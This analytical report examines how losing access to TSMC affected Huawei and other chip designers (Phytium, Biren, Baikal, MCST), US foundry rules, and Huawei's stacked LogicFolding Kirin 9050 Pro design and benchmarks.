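TSMC probably delivered almost all of the Kirin 9000s between the start of July and 14 September 2020. It reported no separate 5 nm revenue for the second quarter, when its 7 nm and 16 nm processes accounted for all of its advanced revenue. In the third quarter, 5 nm chips made up 8% of its wafer revenue, or a little under $1 billion, most of which presumably came from Apple and Huawei.

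A 300 mm wafer has room for about 600 chips the size of the Kirin 9000. If 500 of them worked and a wafer cost $17,000, five million chips would require 10,000 wafers and cost about $170 million, or roughly a fifth of TSMC's 5 nm revenue for the quarter. Three million chips would account for roughly a tenth. The yield and wafer price are unpublished, but both assumptions are reasonable for a new process.

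The speculative figure is plausible but could easily be too low. If Huawei had received a third of the 5 nm wafers by value, it would have got eight or nine million chips.

Even five million chips wouldn't have supported Huawei's phone business for long. At the Mate 40 Pro's European launch price of €1,199, five million phones would have sold for about €6 billion, or 48 billion yuan, which is about a tenth of Huawei's consumer revenue for 2020. Huawei would have received less than that because the price included sales tax and the retailer's share.

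### The Kirin 9006C

Some of Huawei's stock of TSMC chips lasted much longer than one generation of phones. When Huawei put the Kirin 9006C chip in its Qingyun L540 laptop, people wondered whether SMIC had developed a 5 nm process. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports that the chip came from TSMC. It was made with the same process as the Kirin 9000 and had the same wiring layers, and its markings showed that it was packaged in week 35 of 2020.

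Week 35 ran from 24 to 30 August, about two weeks before the deadline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC*, the laptop's chip had the same specifications as the Kirin 9000, and the "CN" in its markings suggests that a company in China packaged it. The Kirin 9000 chips that TechInsights examined earlier were marked "TW" for Taiwan.

Tom's Hardware couldn't explain why Huawei had left such an expensive chip unused for over three years. A reader commented on the article that an earlier laptop, the Qingyun L420, had apparently used the same chip. If so, Huawei was using up its stock slowly, perhaps by saving the chips for products with low sales. One laptop is weak evidence of how many chips were left, but it shows that a designer can launch a product with an advanced chip years after losing the foundry that made it.

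Huawei's stocks of other chips may have been larger. In a March 2021 headline, the Asia Business Daily quoted Huawei as having "Sufficient Stockpiled for 2 Years". That is believable for network equipment, which Huawei sells in much smaller numbers than phones, but hard to believe for phones, since their sales fell that same year.

### Huawei's sales after the cut-off

Huawei's revenue fell year on year in the last quarter of 2020, right after TSMC's deliveries stopped. Fortune (2021) calls this the company's first such quarterly decline. Revenue for 2020 as a whole still grew modestly because the decline came so late in the year.

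| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change from previous year | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | +19.5% | 59.3 |
| 2019 | 858.8 | +19.1% | 62.7 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +3.8% | 64.6 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | −28.6% | 113.7 |

Huawei's consumer business, which sells phones, laptops and watches, brought in 243.4 billion yuan in 2021. Chinascope's *ESMC* gives the decline from 2020 as 49.6%, which implies revenue of about 483 billion yuan that year. The drop of around 240 billion yuan accounted for 94% of the company's total decline in revenue.

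Huawei's other businesses did much better. TechNode (2022) reports that revenue from telecoms carriers fell by 7% and revenue from other business customers rose by 2%. Both units also needed chips from foundries, but fewer per yuan of sales, and network operators don't expect a new processor every year. A company can meet that kind of demand from stock for much longer.

Huawei's net profit is a poor measure of the damage, because it rose by 76% in 2021 while revenue fell by more than a quarter. *Huawei Logs First Annual Revenue Drop* (Li, 2022) attributes the increase to asset sales and better operating efficiency.

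In March 2021 Neil Shah of Counterpoint, a market research firm, told Fortune that the restrictions could reduce Huawei's smartphone revenue by about $30 billion that year. Revenue from Huawei's consumer business fell by about $37 billion, though this figure includes more than phones and the restrictions weren't the only cause.

### Google, Honor and Qualcomm

Huawei blamed the decline on US sanctions, the pandemic and weaker demand. Three other events complicate the comparison between 2020 and 2021.

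Huawei lost access to Google's app store and other services for its new phones in 2019, and few people in Europe wanted an expensive Android phone without them. This probably hurt Huawei before TSMC stopped deliveries. Converge Digest reports that Huawei's 2020 revenue grew by 15.4% in China but fell by 12.2% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and by 24.5% in the Americas. These figures cover the whole company, so they also reflect foreign restrictions on its network equipment.

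Losing access to Google's services can't explain most of Huawei's fall in revenue in 2021. Phones sold in China don't use those services, and Huawei earned only 306 billion yuan outside China in 2020, including from network equipment. It would have had to lose more than 80% of that foreign revenue in one year to account for the whole decline. The timing doesn't fit either, since Huawei's total revenue grew by 19% in 2019, the year it lost Google, and by 4% in 2020.

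The sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, matters more. Huawei's shareholder representatives approved it in 2020, according to the company's annual report for that year. Honor's sales counted towards Huawei's revenue for most of 2020 but not in 2021, so some of the apparent decline is due to the sale. If Honor brought in a fifth of consumer revenue in 2020, revenue from the rest of the consumer business fell by 37% rather than 50%. If Honor brought in a third, the fall was only 24%.

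Huawei might well have kept Honor if it had still been able to get chips. As a separate company, Honor could buy chips that Huawei couldn't. The revenue Huawei lost by selling Honor can therefore reasonably be counted as part of what the cut-off cost it, but not as evidence that customers stopped buying Huawei-branded phones.

The US government licensed Qualcomm to sell Huawei phone chips limited to 4G, and Huawei used them in some of its flagship phones in 2021 and 2022. Without these chips, Huawei's sales would presumably have fallen further. But the phones that used them lacked 5G, a feature buyers cared about and one that Huawei's earlier Kirin 9000 chip had supported.

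Losing TSMC was probably the main cause of the 50% decline in 2021, especially if the sale of Honor counts as one of its consequences. The share of the decline it explains is much less certain.

### How long each effect took

The loss of TSMC affected Huawei at very different speeds. The table counts months from the May rule and from the last deliveries.

| Event | Date | Months after the May rule | Months after the last deliveries |
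|---|---|---|---|
| End of supply from TSMC | 14 September 2020 | 4 | 0 |
| First fall in quarterly revenue | October to December 2020 | 5–7 | 1–3 |
| First missing flagship chip | around October 2021 | 17 | 13 |
| Flagship chip made in China | August 2023 | 39 | 35 |
| Old TSMC chip still in a new laptop | after August 2023 | more than 39 | more than 35 |

HiSilicon had been releasing a flagship phone chip about once a year, which suggests that a successor to the Kirin 9000 was due in the autumn of 2021. None appeared. It is even less clear when Huawei's stocks ran out, and the laptop gives only the earliest date by which the last few chips could have been used up. Huawei's use of Qualcomm chips from 2021 suggests that Kirin phone chips were already scarce by then.

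Huawei's sales fell about a year before it missed a product launch. HiSilicon had finished designing the Kirin 9000 before the rule took effect, so Huawei could still launch its flagship on time, but it couldn't make enough phones. The rule's effect didn't show in Huawei's product announcements in late 2020.

The lack of a new flagship chip in 2021 also meant wasted design work. HiSilicon must already have been working on its next flagship or two when the rule arrived, and SMIC couldn't use any layout drawn for a TSMC process.

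Some of the 39 months before the Kirin 9000S went into getting SMIC's process ready for a large phone chip. But if HiSilicon had started designing a chip for SMIC in the summer of 2020, it would have needed about three years even if the process had already been finished. The 39 months are therefore not a good measure of how long China needed to catch up in fabrication. Design and process work probably overlapped, and the launch date is not enough to tell which took longer.

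How long Huawei took to get a replacement also depends on what counts as one. In August 2023 it could again sell a flagship phone with its own processor and a 5G modem. But if a replacement needs as many transistors as the Kirin 9000, Huawei didn't have one until the Kirin 9030 in late 2025, about five and a half years after the May 2020 rule.

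## Other chip designers that lost their foundry

When Huawei lost TSMC, it had four months' notice, a stock of finished chips and plenty of cash. Even so, HiSilicon's revenue fell from $8.2 billion in 2020 to $1.5 billion in 2021, according to Gartner figures in the South China Morning Post's *China’s semiconductor ambitions take a hit after Huawei’s HiSilicon drops out*. The designers that lost TSMC after Huawei had far less money and got little or no notice.

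### Phytium

Phytium, based in Tianjin, designs processors for servers and desktop computers. On 8 April 2021 the US government put it on the Entity List along with six other Chinese supercomputing organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security accused all seven, in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), of buying American goods for work that supports China's military. Suppliers that applied for a licence could expect a refusal, and only goods already in transit could still go through.

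The listing was milder than the Huawei rule because it didn't extend to chips made abroad with American equipment. Caixin Global (2021) reports that a source told Bloomberg Phytium could keep buying from TSMC. TSMC apparently stopped anyway. About a week after the listing, Feng and Pan's *US-China tech war* cited one unnamed person who said TSMC was taking no new orders from Phytium but would complete the earlier ones. TSMC wouldn't comment.

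Alchip, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other companies, provides firmer evidence. Taipei Times (2021) reports that five days after the listing, Alchip announced it had halted all production and shipments for Phytium. Phytium had provided 39% of Alchip's revenue in 2020, or about $97 million. Alchip's shares fell 28% in four trading days, but the company still expected its revenue to grow by at least 20% that year, and its chief executive said its design capacity was full. Like TSMC after it lost Huawei, Alchip could replace its biggest customer much faster than Phytium could find another supplier.

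Because Alchip is a design company, Phytium probably lost outside help with design as well as its access to a factory.

Phytium survived the loss of its foundry. Tom's Hardware reports that by December 2024 the company had sold more than 10 million processors, most of them for national projects and key industries. A year later, Phytium (2025) announced that a large state-owned bank had ordered 10,000 laptops with one of its chips. The 10 million figure seems to cover the company's whole history, so it doesn't show how far sales fell after that loss or when they recovered.

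It's also unclear who makes the newer chips. SMIC is the obvious candidate, since Phytium's main server chip in 2021 used a 16 nm process and SMIC already had a 14 nm one.

### Biren

Biren lost access to TSMC in two steps. In October 2022 the United States restricted the most powerful AI chips, and TSMC halted production of all Biren's products that month. Biren reportedly lowered the BR100's data rate to bring it under the new limits. This kind of change reduces performance somewhat but doesn't require a new factory, so it would have been an easy fix if it had worked for long.

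A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put Biren, its rival Moore Threads and their subsidiaries on the Entity List. This listing covered certain chips made abroad, whatever their speed, so a slower BR100 no longer helped. The Standard attributes Biren's loss of TSMC to the 2023 listing. TSMC may have made some chips for Biren in the year between, or the newspaper may have simplified the story.

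Biren could keep using whatever it had bought before the listing. It had barely started selling chips, with revenue of only 0.5 million yuan in 2022, so it had few sales to lose. But it lost between 1.4 and 1.8 billion yuan a year from 2022 to 2024, and one of its co-founders left.

Biren Technology's revenue then grew from 62 million yuan in 2023 to 337 million in 2024 and about 1,035 million in 2025. According to Bamboo Works, about 976 million of the 2025 total came in the second half. Biren's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 1,235.5 million yuan for the first half of 2026, 21 times as much as a year earlier. This was only 27% more than in the previous six months.

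Biren found Chinese suppliers for the parts it could no longer import. It now ships the BR106 and BR166 in volume, rather than the BR100. It is unclear how many of the chips it sold in 2023 and 2024 were made by TSMC before Biren lost access to the foundry.

The recovery is also small in volume. Jon Peddie Research estimates that Biren shipped 13,100 units in 2025, and lists the lower yields of Chinese foundries among the company's main risks. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 60 times as many AI chips that year.

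### Baikal and MCST

Baikal Electronics and MCST, Russia's two best-known processor designers, lost TSMC as their foundry in February 2022, when the United States and Taiwan restricted chip exports after the invasion of Ukraine. Baikal builds its processors around Arm cores, while MCST uses its own instruction set for its Elbrus processors. TSMC made both companies' main products on a 28 nm process and their newest server chips on a 16 nm one.

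Neither company had a comparable foundry to switch to. Mikron, Russia's most advanced commercial chipmaker, works at about 90 nm. Node names in those older generations were closer to real sizes, so they can be used to estimate the loss roughly. A 90 nm chip fits only about a tenth as many transistors as a 28 nm chip of the same area ((28/90)² ≈ 0.10). Even excellent design is unlikely to make up for that in a server processor. Other foreign foundries couldn't easily take over production, because the US rules applied to them too.

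Britain sanctioned Baikal and MCST in May 2022, which cut Baikal off from new Arm licences. MCST didn't need Arm for its designs, but that made no visible difference because it still had no factory to make its chips. No comparable processor made in Russia appears to have reached the market since, though there is little public information on either company's output.

This is probably the clearest case of fabrication as the binding constraint, but it is a poor guide to China because SMIC was about five generations ahead of Mikron.

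### TSMC's dies in Huawei's AI chips

Huawei kept getting chips made by TSMC, although not openly. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found that TSMC had made its main computing die. TSMC had produced dies of this design for Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which was not on the Entity List at the time. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied having had any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

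SemiAnalysis's estimates of the quantity rose sharply within a year. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote of "thousands" of TSMC wafers, which they considered a low volume compared with what SMIC was making for Huawei. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. If each die covers about 600 mm², a wafer has room for about 90. The 2.9 million dies would then require more than 32,000 wafers even if every die worked, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 description.

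The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates China for the US Congress, gave a similar figure, nearly three million, in a 2026 report. The two figures are close enough that they may come from the same source.

Huawei could store these dies in a "die bank" and package them later. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Each 910C contains two dies, and each 910B contains one. If nearly all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the two years of shipments would use just under 2 million dies. The TSMC stock alone could have covered that, before packaging losses.

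In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026. They wrote that Huawei's output would have been much lower without it.

SMIC was also making Ascend dies during the same period, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly what share. The House Select Committee on the CCP, citing research from the Institute for Progress, says that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found stockpiled foreign components rather than Chinese-made ones. But there have been few such teardowns, and the committee tends to give low estimates of SMIC's abilities. It also says that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips at production volume, which is hard to reconcile with several generations of Huawei phones using SMIC-made Kirin chips.

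Huawei's shipments of AI chips in 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories could do. After the 2020 cut-off, Huawei's phone revenue fell within months, but its AI chips still depended partly on TSMC five years later. Patel and colleagues also believe that TSMC made Huawei's newer server processor on a 5 nm process, but they offer less evidence for this than for the Ascend dies.

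### The November 2024 stop

In response to the discovery, TSMC told other Chinese customers in November 2024 that it would stop taking their orders for chips on its 7 nm and finer processes, and gave them only days to prepare. Silicon UK's *TSMC Suspends Advanced Chip Orders For China Customers* gives the starting date as 11 November. *Further Chip Restrictions on China* gives it as 13 November, attributes the decision to US orders and names Alibaba and Baidu among the customers.

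The stop can't have covered every advanced chip, because Xiaomi launched a 3 nm phone processor made by TSMC six months later. The stop seems to have been aimed at AI chips, and All About Industries mentions graphics processors and similar chips for data centres.

The carmaker Li Auto had developed a driver-assistance chip with Alchip, the company that had dropped Phytium, and planned to have TSMC make it on a 5 nm process, with tape-out due at the end of 2024. TrendForce's *Taiwan’s Alchip Adjusts Chip Design for Chinese Automakers to Meet U.S. Standards* (2025) reports that the application for the chip failed because of US limits on AI computing power. Alchip then began adjusting its designs to comply.

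Observers expected the other customers to try Samsung, which had spare capacity, or SMIC. Samsung was an uncertain alternative because it depends on American equipment as much as TSMC does. SMIC had a suitable process but not enough capacity. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese authorities were rationing SMIC's output and directing it to Huawei. A smaller designer with a finished layout for SMIC's process could therefore still have to wait for wafers.

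### The foundry rule of January 2025

Before 2025, a foundry largely had to work out for itself who would use a chip and whether the chip was powerful enough to need a licence. A customer that lied to the foundry could get chips it wasn't entitled to. BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.

The rule presumes that any logic chip made on a 14/16 nm or finer process is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can set this presumption aside if BIS has approved the designer, or if a trusted manufacturer or packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Somewhat higher limits can apply to chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that most large AI chips use.

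Counting transistors is a sensible test because a customer can't easily hide a chip's size from its manufacturer. The limit also separates most phone chips, such as Xiaomi's XRING O3 with 24 billion transistors, from large AI chips, such as Biren's BR100 with 77 billion.

However, the House Select Committee on the CCP calls the exemption "a fundamental flaw". It argues that a designer never vetted by BIS could keep an AI chip under the limit and still exceed the performance that US rules allow. This is plausible because, at the BR100's rated speed per transistor, a chip with 30 billion transistors would reach about 400 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, more than the 312 of Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from China in 2022. At the A100's speed per transistor, it would reach only about 170. Biren's ratings are probably optimistic, so most designs would likely fall between 170 and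 400 teraflops.

The committee wants Congress to have BIS remove the exemptions and vet designers faster. Patel and colleagues provide another argument for a stricter rule, which is that SMIC has more capacity left for AI chips as long as TSMC can make phone chips for Xiaomi and Oppo. But without the exemptions, ordinary phone chips would also have to wait for approval. If approvals were slow, Chinese phone makers would have a strong reason to pay for SMIC's next process, and SMIC would gain the large commercial customers it now lacks.

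Enforcement may matter as much as the threshold. Reuters reported in 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the Ascend dies, which gives every foundry a reason to refuse doubtful orders. But disputes over classification continue, including one over the S60, an AI chip from the Chinese designer Enflame.

### How typical was Huawei?

| Designer | Date of cut | Process lost | Fallback | First visible effect | Outcome |
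|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (phone chips) | May to September 2020 | TSMC 5 nm | Stock, then SMIC N+2 | Revenue fell within three months of the last deliveries | New flagship chip 39 months after the rule |
| Phytium | April 2021 | TSMC 16 nm | Earlier orders, then probably SMIC | Alchip stopped production within five days | More than 10 million processors sold by December 2024 |
| Baikal | February 2022 | TSMC 28 and 16 nm | Mikron, about 90 nm | TSMC stopped supply within days | No comparable Russian-made chip |
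| MCST | February 2022 | TSMC 28 and 16 nm | Mikron, about 90 nm | TSMC stopped supply within days | No comparable Russian-made chip |
| Biren | October 2022, listed October 2023 | TSMC 7 nm | Chinese suppliers | TSMC halted production the same month | About 1 billion yuan in revenue in 2025 |
| Chinese AI chip designers | November 2024 | TSMC 7 nm and finer | SMIC, with Huawei first in line, or a redesign | Li Auto's application failed within about two months | Mixed or not yet clear |

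Huawei's deliveries continued for four months, but the other designers' supply ended within days or weeks, except for orders that TSMC had already accepted. The 2021 and 2023 listings exempted only goods in transit.

Huawei and Biren both took about three years to resume selling an important product in quantity. Designing a large chip takes roughly as long, which may explain the similarity. But Biren's sales rose sharply in the second half of 2025, around the time Beijing reportedly told state-backed data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Demand could explain the timing just as well as a new supply of wafers could.

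Six cases are too few to establish a normal delay, and they aren't a random sample. The US government targeted several of these companies because it thought they mattered to China's military or AI industry, which gave the Chinese government more reason to rescue them. An ordinary designer might have closed. Failures are also less well documented. Biren had to publish years of accounts to sell its shares in Hong Kong, and Phytium has good reason to announce a big laptop order, but companies seldom announce that they have dropped a processor.

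A few differences between the cases probably explain much of why a cut-off hurts some designers sooner than others. Stockpiles help longest when a product changes slowly. TSMC promised to finish Phytium's earlier orders, which would have kept chips coming for some months, and government desktop computers don't need a new processor model every year. Biren had almost no products to stockpile in 2022 but seems to have learned from that. In June 2026 it held 1,215 million yuan of inventories, enough for about ten months of sales at its recent rate. It had also paid 1,534 million yuan in advance for inventories and services, more than three times as much as six months earlier.

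A domestic foundry helps a designer only if its process is close to the one the designer has lost. Phytium could look for a 14 nm process to replace a 16 nm one. Biren needed a 7 nm-class process, which China had, but Biren had to compete with Huawei for wafers. Baikal and MCST would have had to use processes several generations older.

Cash determines whether a designer lasts until the replacement is ready. Biren's operations used about 3 billion yuan from 2022 to 2024, far more than its total sales, and it survived because investors, including state-linked funds, had put in more than 9 billion yuan before it went public. Phytium belongs to a state-owned technology group, so it presumably had similar support. A private start-up in Biren's position with only enough cash for one year would probably have failed, however good its design was.

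A designer without a foundry can also lose its customers to competitors. Huawei's phone customers could buy an iPhone instead in 2021, but Phytium's government customers couldn't easily switch to Intel or AMD because Beijing was blocking American processors from government use. Access to imported AI chips depends on both the American and Chinese governments. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, and the House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that more than 400,000 could reach leading Chinese companies. Biren's revenue still grew in the following months, perhaps because Chinese demand for AI chips was large enough for both Biren and Nvidia.

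## How far design can make up for weaker fabrication

The designers that lost access to TSMC had to use a weaker process or wait for a better one. In May 2026 He Tingbo, who leads Huawei's chip business, described another option, keeping the same process and rearranging the circuits. The first phone chip designed this way, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale that September. If the method works as well as Huawei claims, design can partly make up for weaker fabrication, and it becomes harder to say how much of China's lag is due to design and how much to fabrication.

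### Shorter wires instead of smaller transistors

He (2026), in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, argues that shrinking transistors was always a way to save time. Smaller transistors switch faster, and signals have less far to travel between them. She wants engineers to measure progress by delay, which she calls tau (τ), and to reduce it at the level of the transistor, the circuit, the chip and the whole system. Her "tau scaling" rule is a simple formula:

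next generation's delay = this generation's delay / α

Based on Huawei's products, He puts α at about 1.3 per year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving systems and up to 10 for AI. No physical law guarantees these rates. Her roadmap raises the clock speed of Kirin processor cores from 3.1 GHz in 2026 to 4 GHz in 2029, only about 9% a year, so most of the promised gain for phones would have to come from elsewhere.

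The physical argument is stronger. A transistor sends a signal by charging a wire. A longer wire has more resistance and needs more charge, so the delay along a plain wire grows with the square of its length. Designers can break up a long wire with small amplifiers called buffers. The delay then grows only in proportion to length, but the buffers take up area and use power.

Suppose wires cause 40% of the delay on a chip's slowest path. Cutting the wire delay by 30% would reduce the total delay by 12% and let the clock run about 14% faster. He reports that wires in a sample core became about 30% shorter and that the maximum clock speed rose by nearly 13%, so the two figures are at least compatible.

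### Inside the Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei's LogicFolding method shortens a chip's wires by splitting it across two stacked dies. Two circuits that would be far apart on a flat chip can then sit one above the other. Geekerwan had a laboratory slice open a Kirin 9050 Pro, and Bùi describes the results in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*.

The upper die does most of the computing, and SMIC appears to make it on N+3, its densest process. The lower die seems to use the older N+2 process and holds caches, input and output circuits and clock generators. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

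Hybrid bonding joins the dies face to face, fusing copper pads on one directly to copper pads on the other without solder. 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？* reports from a Huawei briefing that the pads are 1.5 micrometres apart and that there are more than 50 million bonds, of which more than 5 million carry useful signals. The total is consistent with the chip's size, since a 120.65 mm² die has room for about 54 million pads in a grid with that spacing.

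The close spacing matters because a signal may otherwise have to travel sideways to reach a free pad, which cancels some of the wire length saved by stacking. He says the pads should be no more than about three times as far apart as the wires in the chip's top metal layer. Huawei's top-layer wires are 720 nm apart, and its pads are about 2.1 times as far apart as that.

The chip also has about 80,000 through-silicon vias, vertical connections that pass through the lower die. They carry power and signals between the chip and the package underneath, while the millions of bonds connect the dies to each other. Other circuits can't be placed close to the vias, which reduces the lower die's usable area by about 8%.

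The fastest processor core has most of its arithmetic units on the upper die and its two private levels of cache on the lower die, directly beneath the units that load and store data. The core uses these caches constantly, and Huawei's Xu Songyu described the route to them as a typical critical path, meaning one that limits clock speed. The graphics unit, AI unit, camera processor and modem also span both dies.

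Designing a chip this way takes new software as well as new layouts. He says existing tools can't properly treat two dies as one design, and that Huawei has built preliminary tools of its own. The method also needs a factory that can align two wafers to within half a micrometre and bond them reliably. Huawei is therefore making up for weak lithography with both design and a different kind of fabrication.

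### How much logic did Huawei stack?

He describes spreading the logic gates of a single slow path across two dies, but photographs of the dies suggest that the first product is less ambitious. According to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), pictures from Kurnal Insights show one die for computing logic and one for caches and other fast memory. In *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (2026), Downing questions how much logic Huawei stacked, because the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits.

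Bùi compares the chip to AMD's 3D V-Cache, which bonds a die of extra cache to a processor. Huawei's design goes a little further than AMD's because it splits the core from even its smallest caches. AMD's processor keeps its private caches beside its cores and can work without the extra die.

Huawei defines LogicFolding to cover memory and analog circuits as well as logic, and He says the first version folds only selected critical paths. The chip fits that definition, but it doesn't yet prove that Huawei can spread ordinary logic over two layers throughout a design.

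Cache is sensible to move first because it shrinks less than logic on newer processes, so Huawei loses relatively little by putting it on an N+2 die. Huawei plans to fold more of the chip and eventually use three or four layers. That will probably be harder, because more of the layers will produce a lot of heat and the design software will have more paths between dies to check.

### Huawei's claims about power

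*Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that the chip has 55% higher transistor density than the Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei also claims that, at equal performance, power use fell by 66% in the AI unit, 58% in the graphics unit and 41% in the processor's performance core.

The 41% figure means different things in two versions of He's paper. In May she wrote that power efficiency had improved by 41%, which would mean using about 29% less power for the same work. In July she wrote that power had fallen by 41%, which would mean a 69% improvement in efficiency.

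Most of the larger claimed power saving could come from a lower voltage. Shorter paths leave more time in each clock cycle, so the transistors can switch more slowly and still finish on time. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that the core's voltage fell from 1.1 V to 0.9 V. Switching power is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so this change alone would reduce it by 33%, since (0.9 / 1.1)² ≈ 0.67. Shorter wires and fewer buffers would have to save 12% of the remaining power, which is believable.

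Folding probably explains less of the improvement in graphics. According to IT之家, Huawei also doubled the number of graphics units and their cache. This saves power at a given speed, as the large graphics unit in the Kirin 9000 did. At its October briefing, Huawei attributed the gains to both folding and a new architecture. It reported a 45% reduction in graphics power rather than 58%, perhaps because it used a different test.

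### What Geekerwan measured

Geekerwan tested the chip in the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three. 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) gives its scores in Geekbench 7.

| Chip | Released | Process | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | TSMC 3 nm | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | TSMC 3 nm | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | TSMC 3 nm | 2,520 | 8,571 |
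| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | TSMC 4 nm | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | SMIC N+3 and N+2 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | SMIC N+3 | 1,596 | 6,802 |

The new chip was 14% faster than the Kirin 9030 Pro on one core and 20% faster on all cores. Huawei claims a 25% gain for the processor. The single-core gain nearly matches the 13% increase in clock speed, which suggests that folding helped raise the clock speed but that the core does little more work per cycle.

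These scores are probably a bit low. The test was not adapted to Huawei's operating system, so the large and middle cores ran at reduced clock speeds, and a thin folding phone sheds heat poorly. 快科技 estimates that the chip's real performance is 10 to 15% higher. Even if its score were 15% higher, Apple's A19 Pro would still be 64% faster on one core.

The power results are more impressive. Geekerwan found that the processor used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro at the same clock speed. That is between He's two versions of the 41% claim, although Huawei's figure covers only the performance core. With all cores in use, the chip was almost as efficient as the Dimensity 9400, which TSMC makes on a 3 nm process. Huawei's earlier chips were furthest behind in efficiency, so this is the best evidence that better design can make up for an older process.

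In games, the Kirin held about the same frame rates as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite and used much less power, according to 快科技. Both phones ran these games at full frame rate, so the lower power use is more informative about the chip than the similar frame rates are.

The AI unit reached 67.7 trillion 8-bit operations per second, up 133% from 29 trillion. Huawei claims a 140% increase. The gain is large, but it is a gain in speed and doesn't confirm the claimed 66% reduction in power at equal performance.

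Huawei also uses software to reduce the working memory a language model needs on the phone. A model with 30 billion parameters would need about 15 GB of memory at four bits per parameter. Huawei keeps the parts that aren't in use in flash storage and says the model then needs less than 2.5 GB of extra working memory. This method doesn't require stacking and would also help on an ordinary chip.

According to IT之家, the research firm Bernstein estimates that the Kirin 9050 Pro has cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three. The multi-core score supports that estimate, since the Kirin was 5% ahead of Apple's three-year-old A17 Pro, but the A17 Pro was still 50% faster on a single core. The size of the lag therefore depends heavily on the test, and for single-core speed it is more than three years.

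### The silicon cost of a second die

Huawei measures density as transistors per square millimetre of the chip's footprint, so it counts the transistors on both dies but the area of only one. The Kirin 9050 Pro's two dies measure 120.65 mm² each, or 241.3 mm² of silicon in total, while the Kirin 9030 Pro has a single die of about 140 mm².

| | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
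| Footprint (mm²) | 140 | 121 | −14% |
| Total silicon (mm²) | 140 | 241 | +72% |
| Huawei's density per mm² of footprint (million) | 155 | 238 | +54% |
| The same density per mm² of silicon (million) | 155 | 119 | −23% |
| Transistors implied by Huawei's density (9030 Pro = 100) | 100 | 132 | +32% |

The new chip has more transistors per square millimetre of footprint but fewer per square millimetre of silicon. Huawei used 72% more silicon to get about 32% more transistors.

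Huawei's formula also gives high numbers. It divides two transistors by the area of a strip one gate spacing wide and one standard cell tall. With the dimensions Ahmad and Wagner measured for N+3, this gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre, which confirms Huawei's starting figure. Ahmad and Wagner's own method, based on a mix of common cells, gives 113 million for the same process. Huawei's formula also describes logic cells, so it is a poor fit for a lower die that is mostly cache.

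Data from He show the same trade-off for the performance core. TechSoda reports that the core's area fell to 62.5% of the old core's. If the core fills that area on both dies, it uses 25% more silicon than before.

Based on chip area alone, SMIC can make about 42% fewer of these chips per wafer than Kirin 9030 Pros, which is a large loss when [advanced wafers](#) are scarce.

The calculation looks better for Huawei if only N+3 wafers are scarce, because each new chip needs 14% less N+3 silicon than the old one. But N+2 is a 7 nm-class process too, and Huawei's AI chips need wafers of that class.

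### Yield and heat

Stacking also multiplies the effect of defects. Huawei bonds whole wafers together and then cuts them up, so a good die can end up attached to a bad one. A factory could avoid this by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones. In TechSoda's article, B. W. Yang of Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University says Huawei chose whole wafers because export controls are stricter on the equipment for bonding single dies.

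If defects fall at random and average one per ten square centimetres, about 87% of Kirin 9030 Pro dies would have none, against 79% of the stacked pairs. With five times as many defects, the shares would be 50% and 30%. Stacking would then give SMIC about 65% fewer defect-free chips from the same wafer area, compared with 42% fewer if there were no defects at all. The real loss may be smaller because designers can build spare rows into a cache to replace faulty ones. He gives a yield of about 100% "with smart redundancy", but lists it among the bonding specifications, so it probably doesn't cover defects in the dies themselves.

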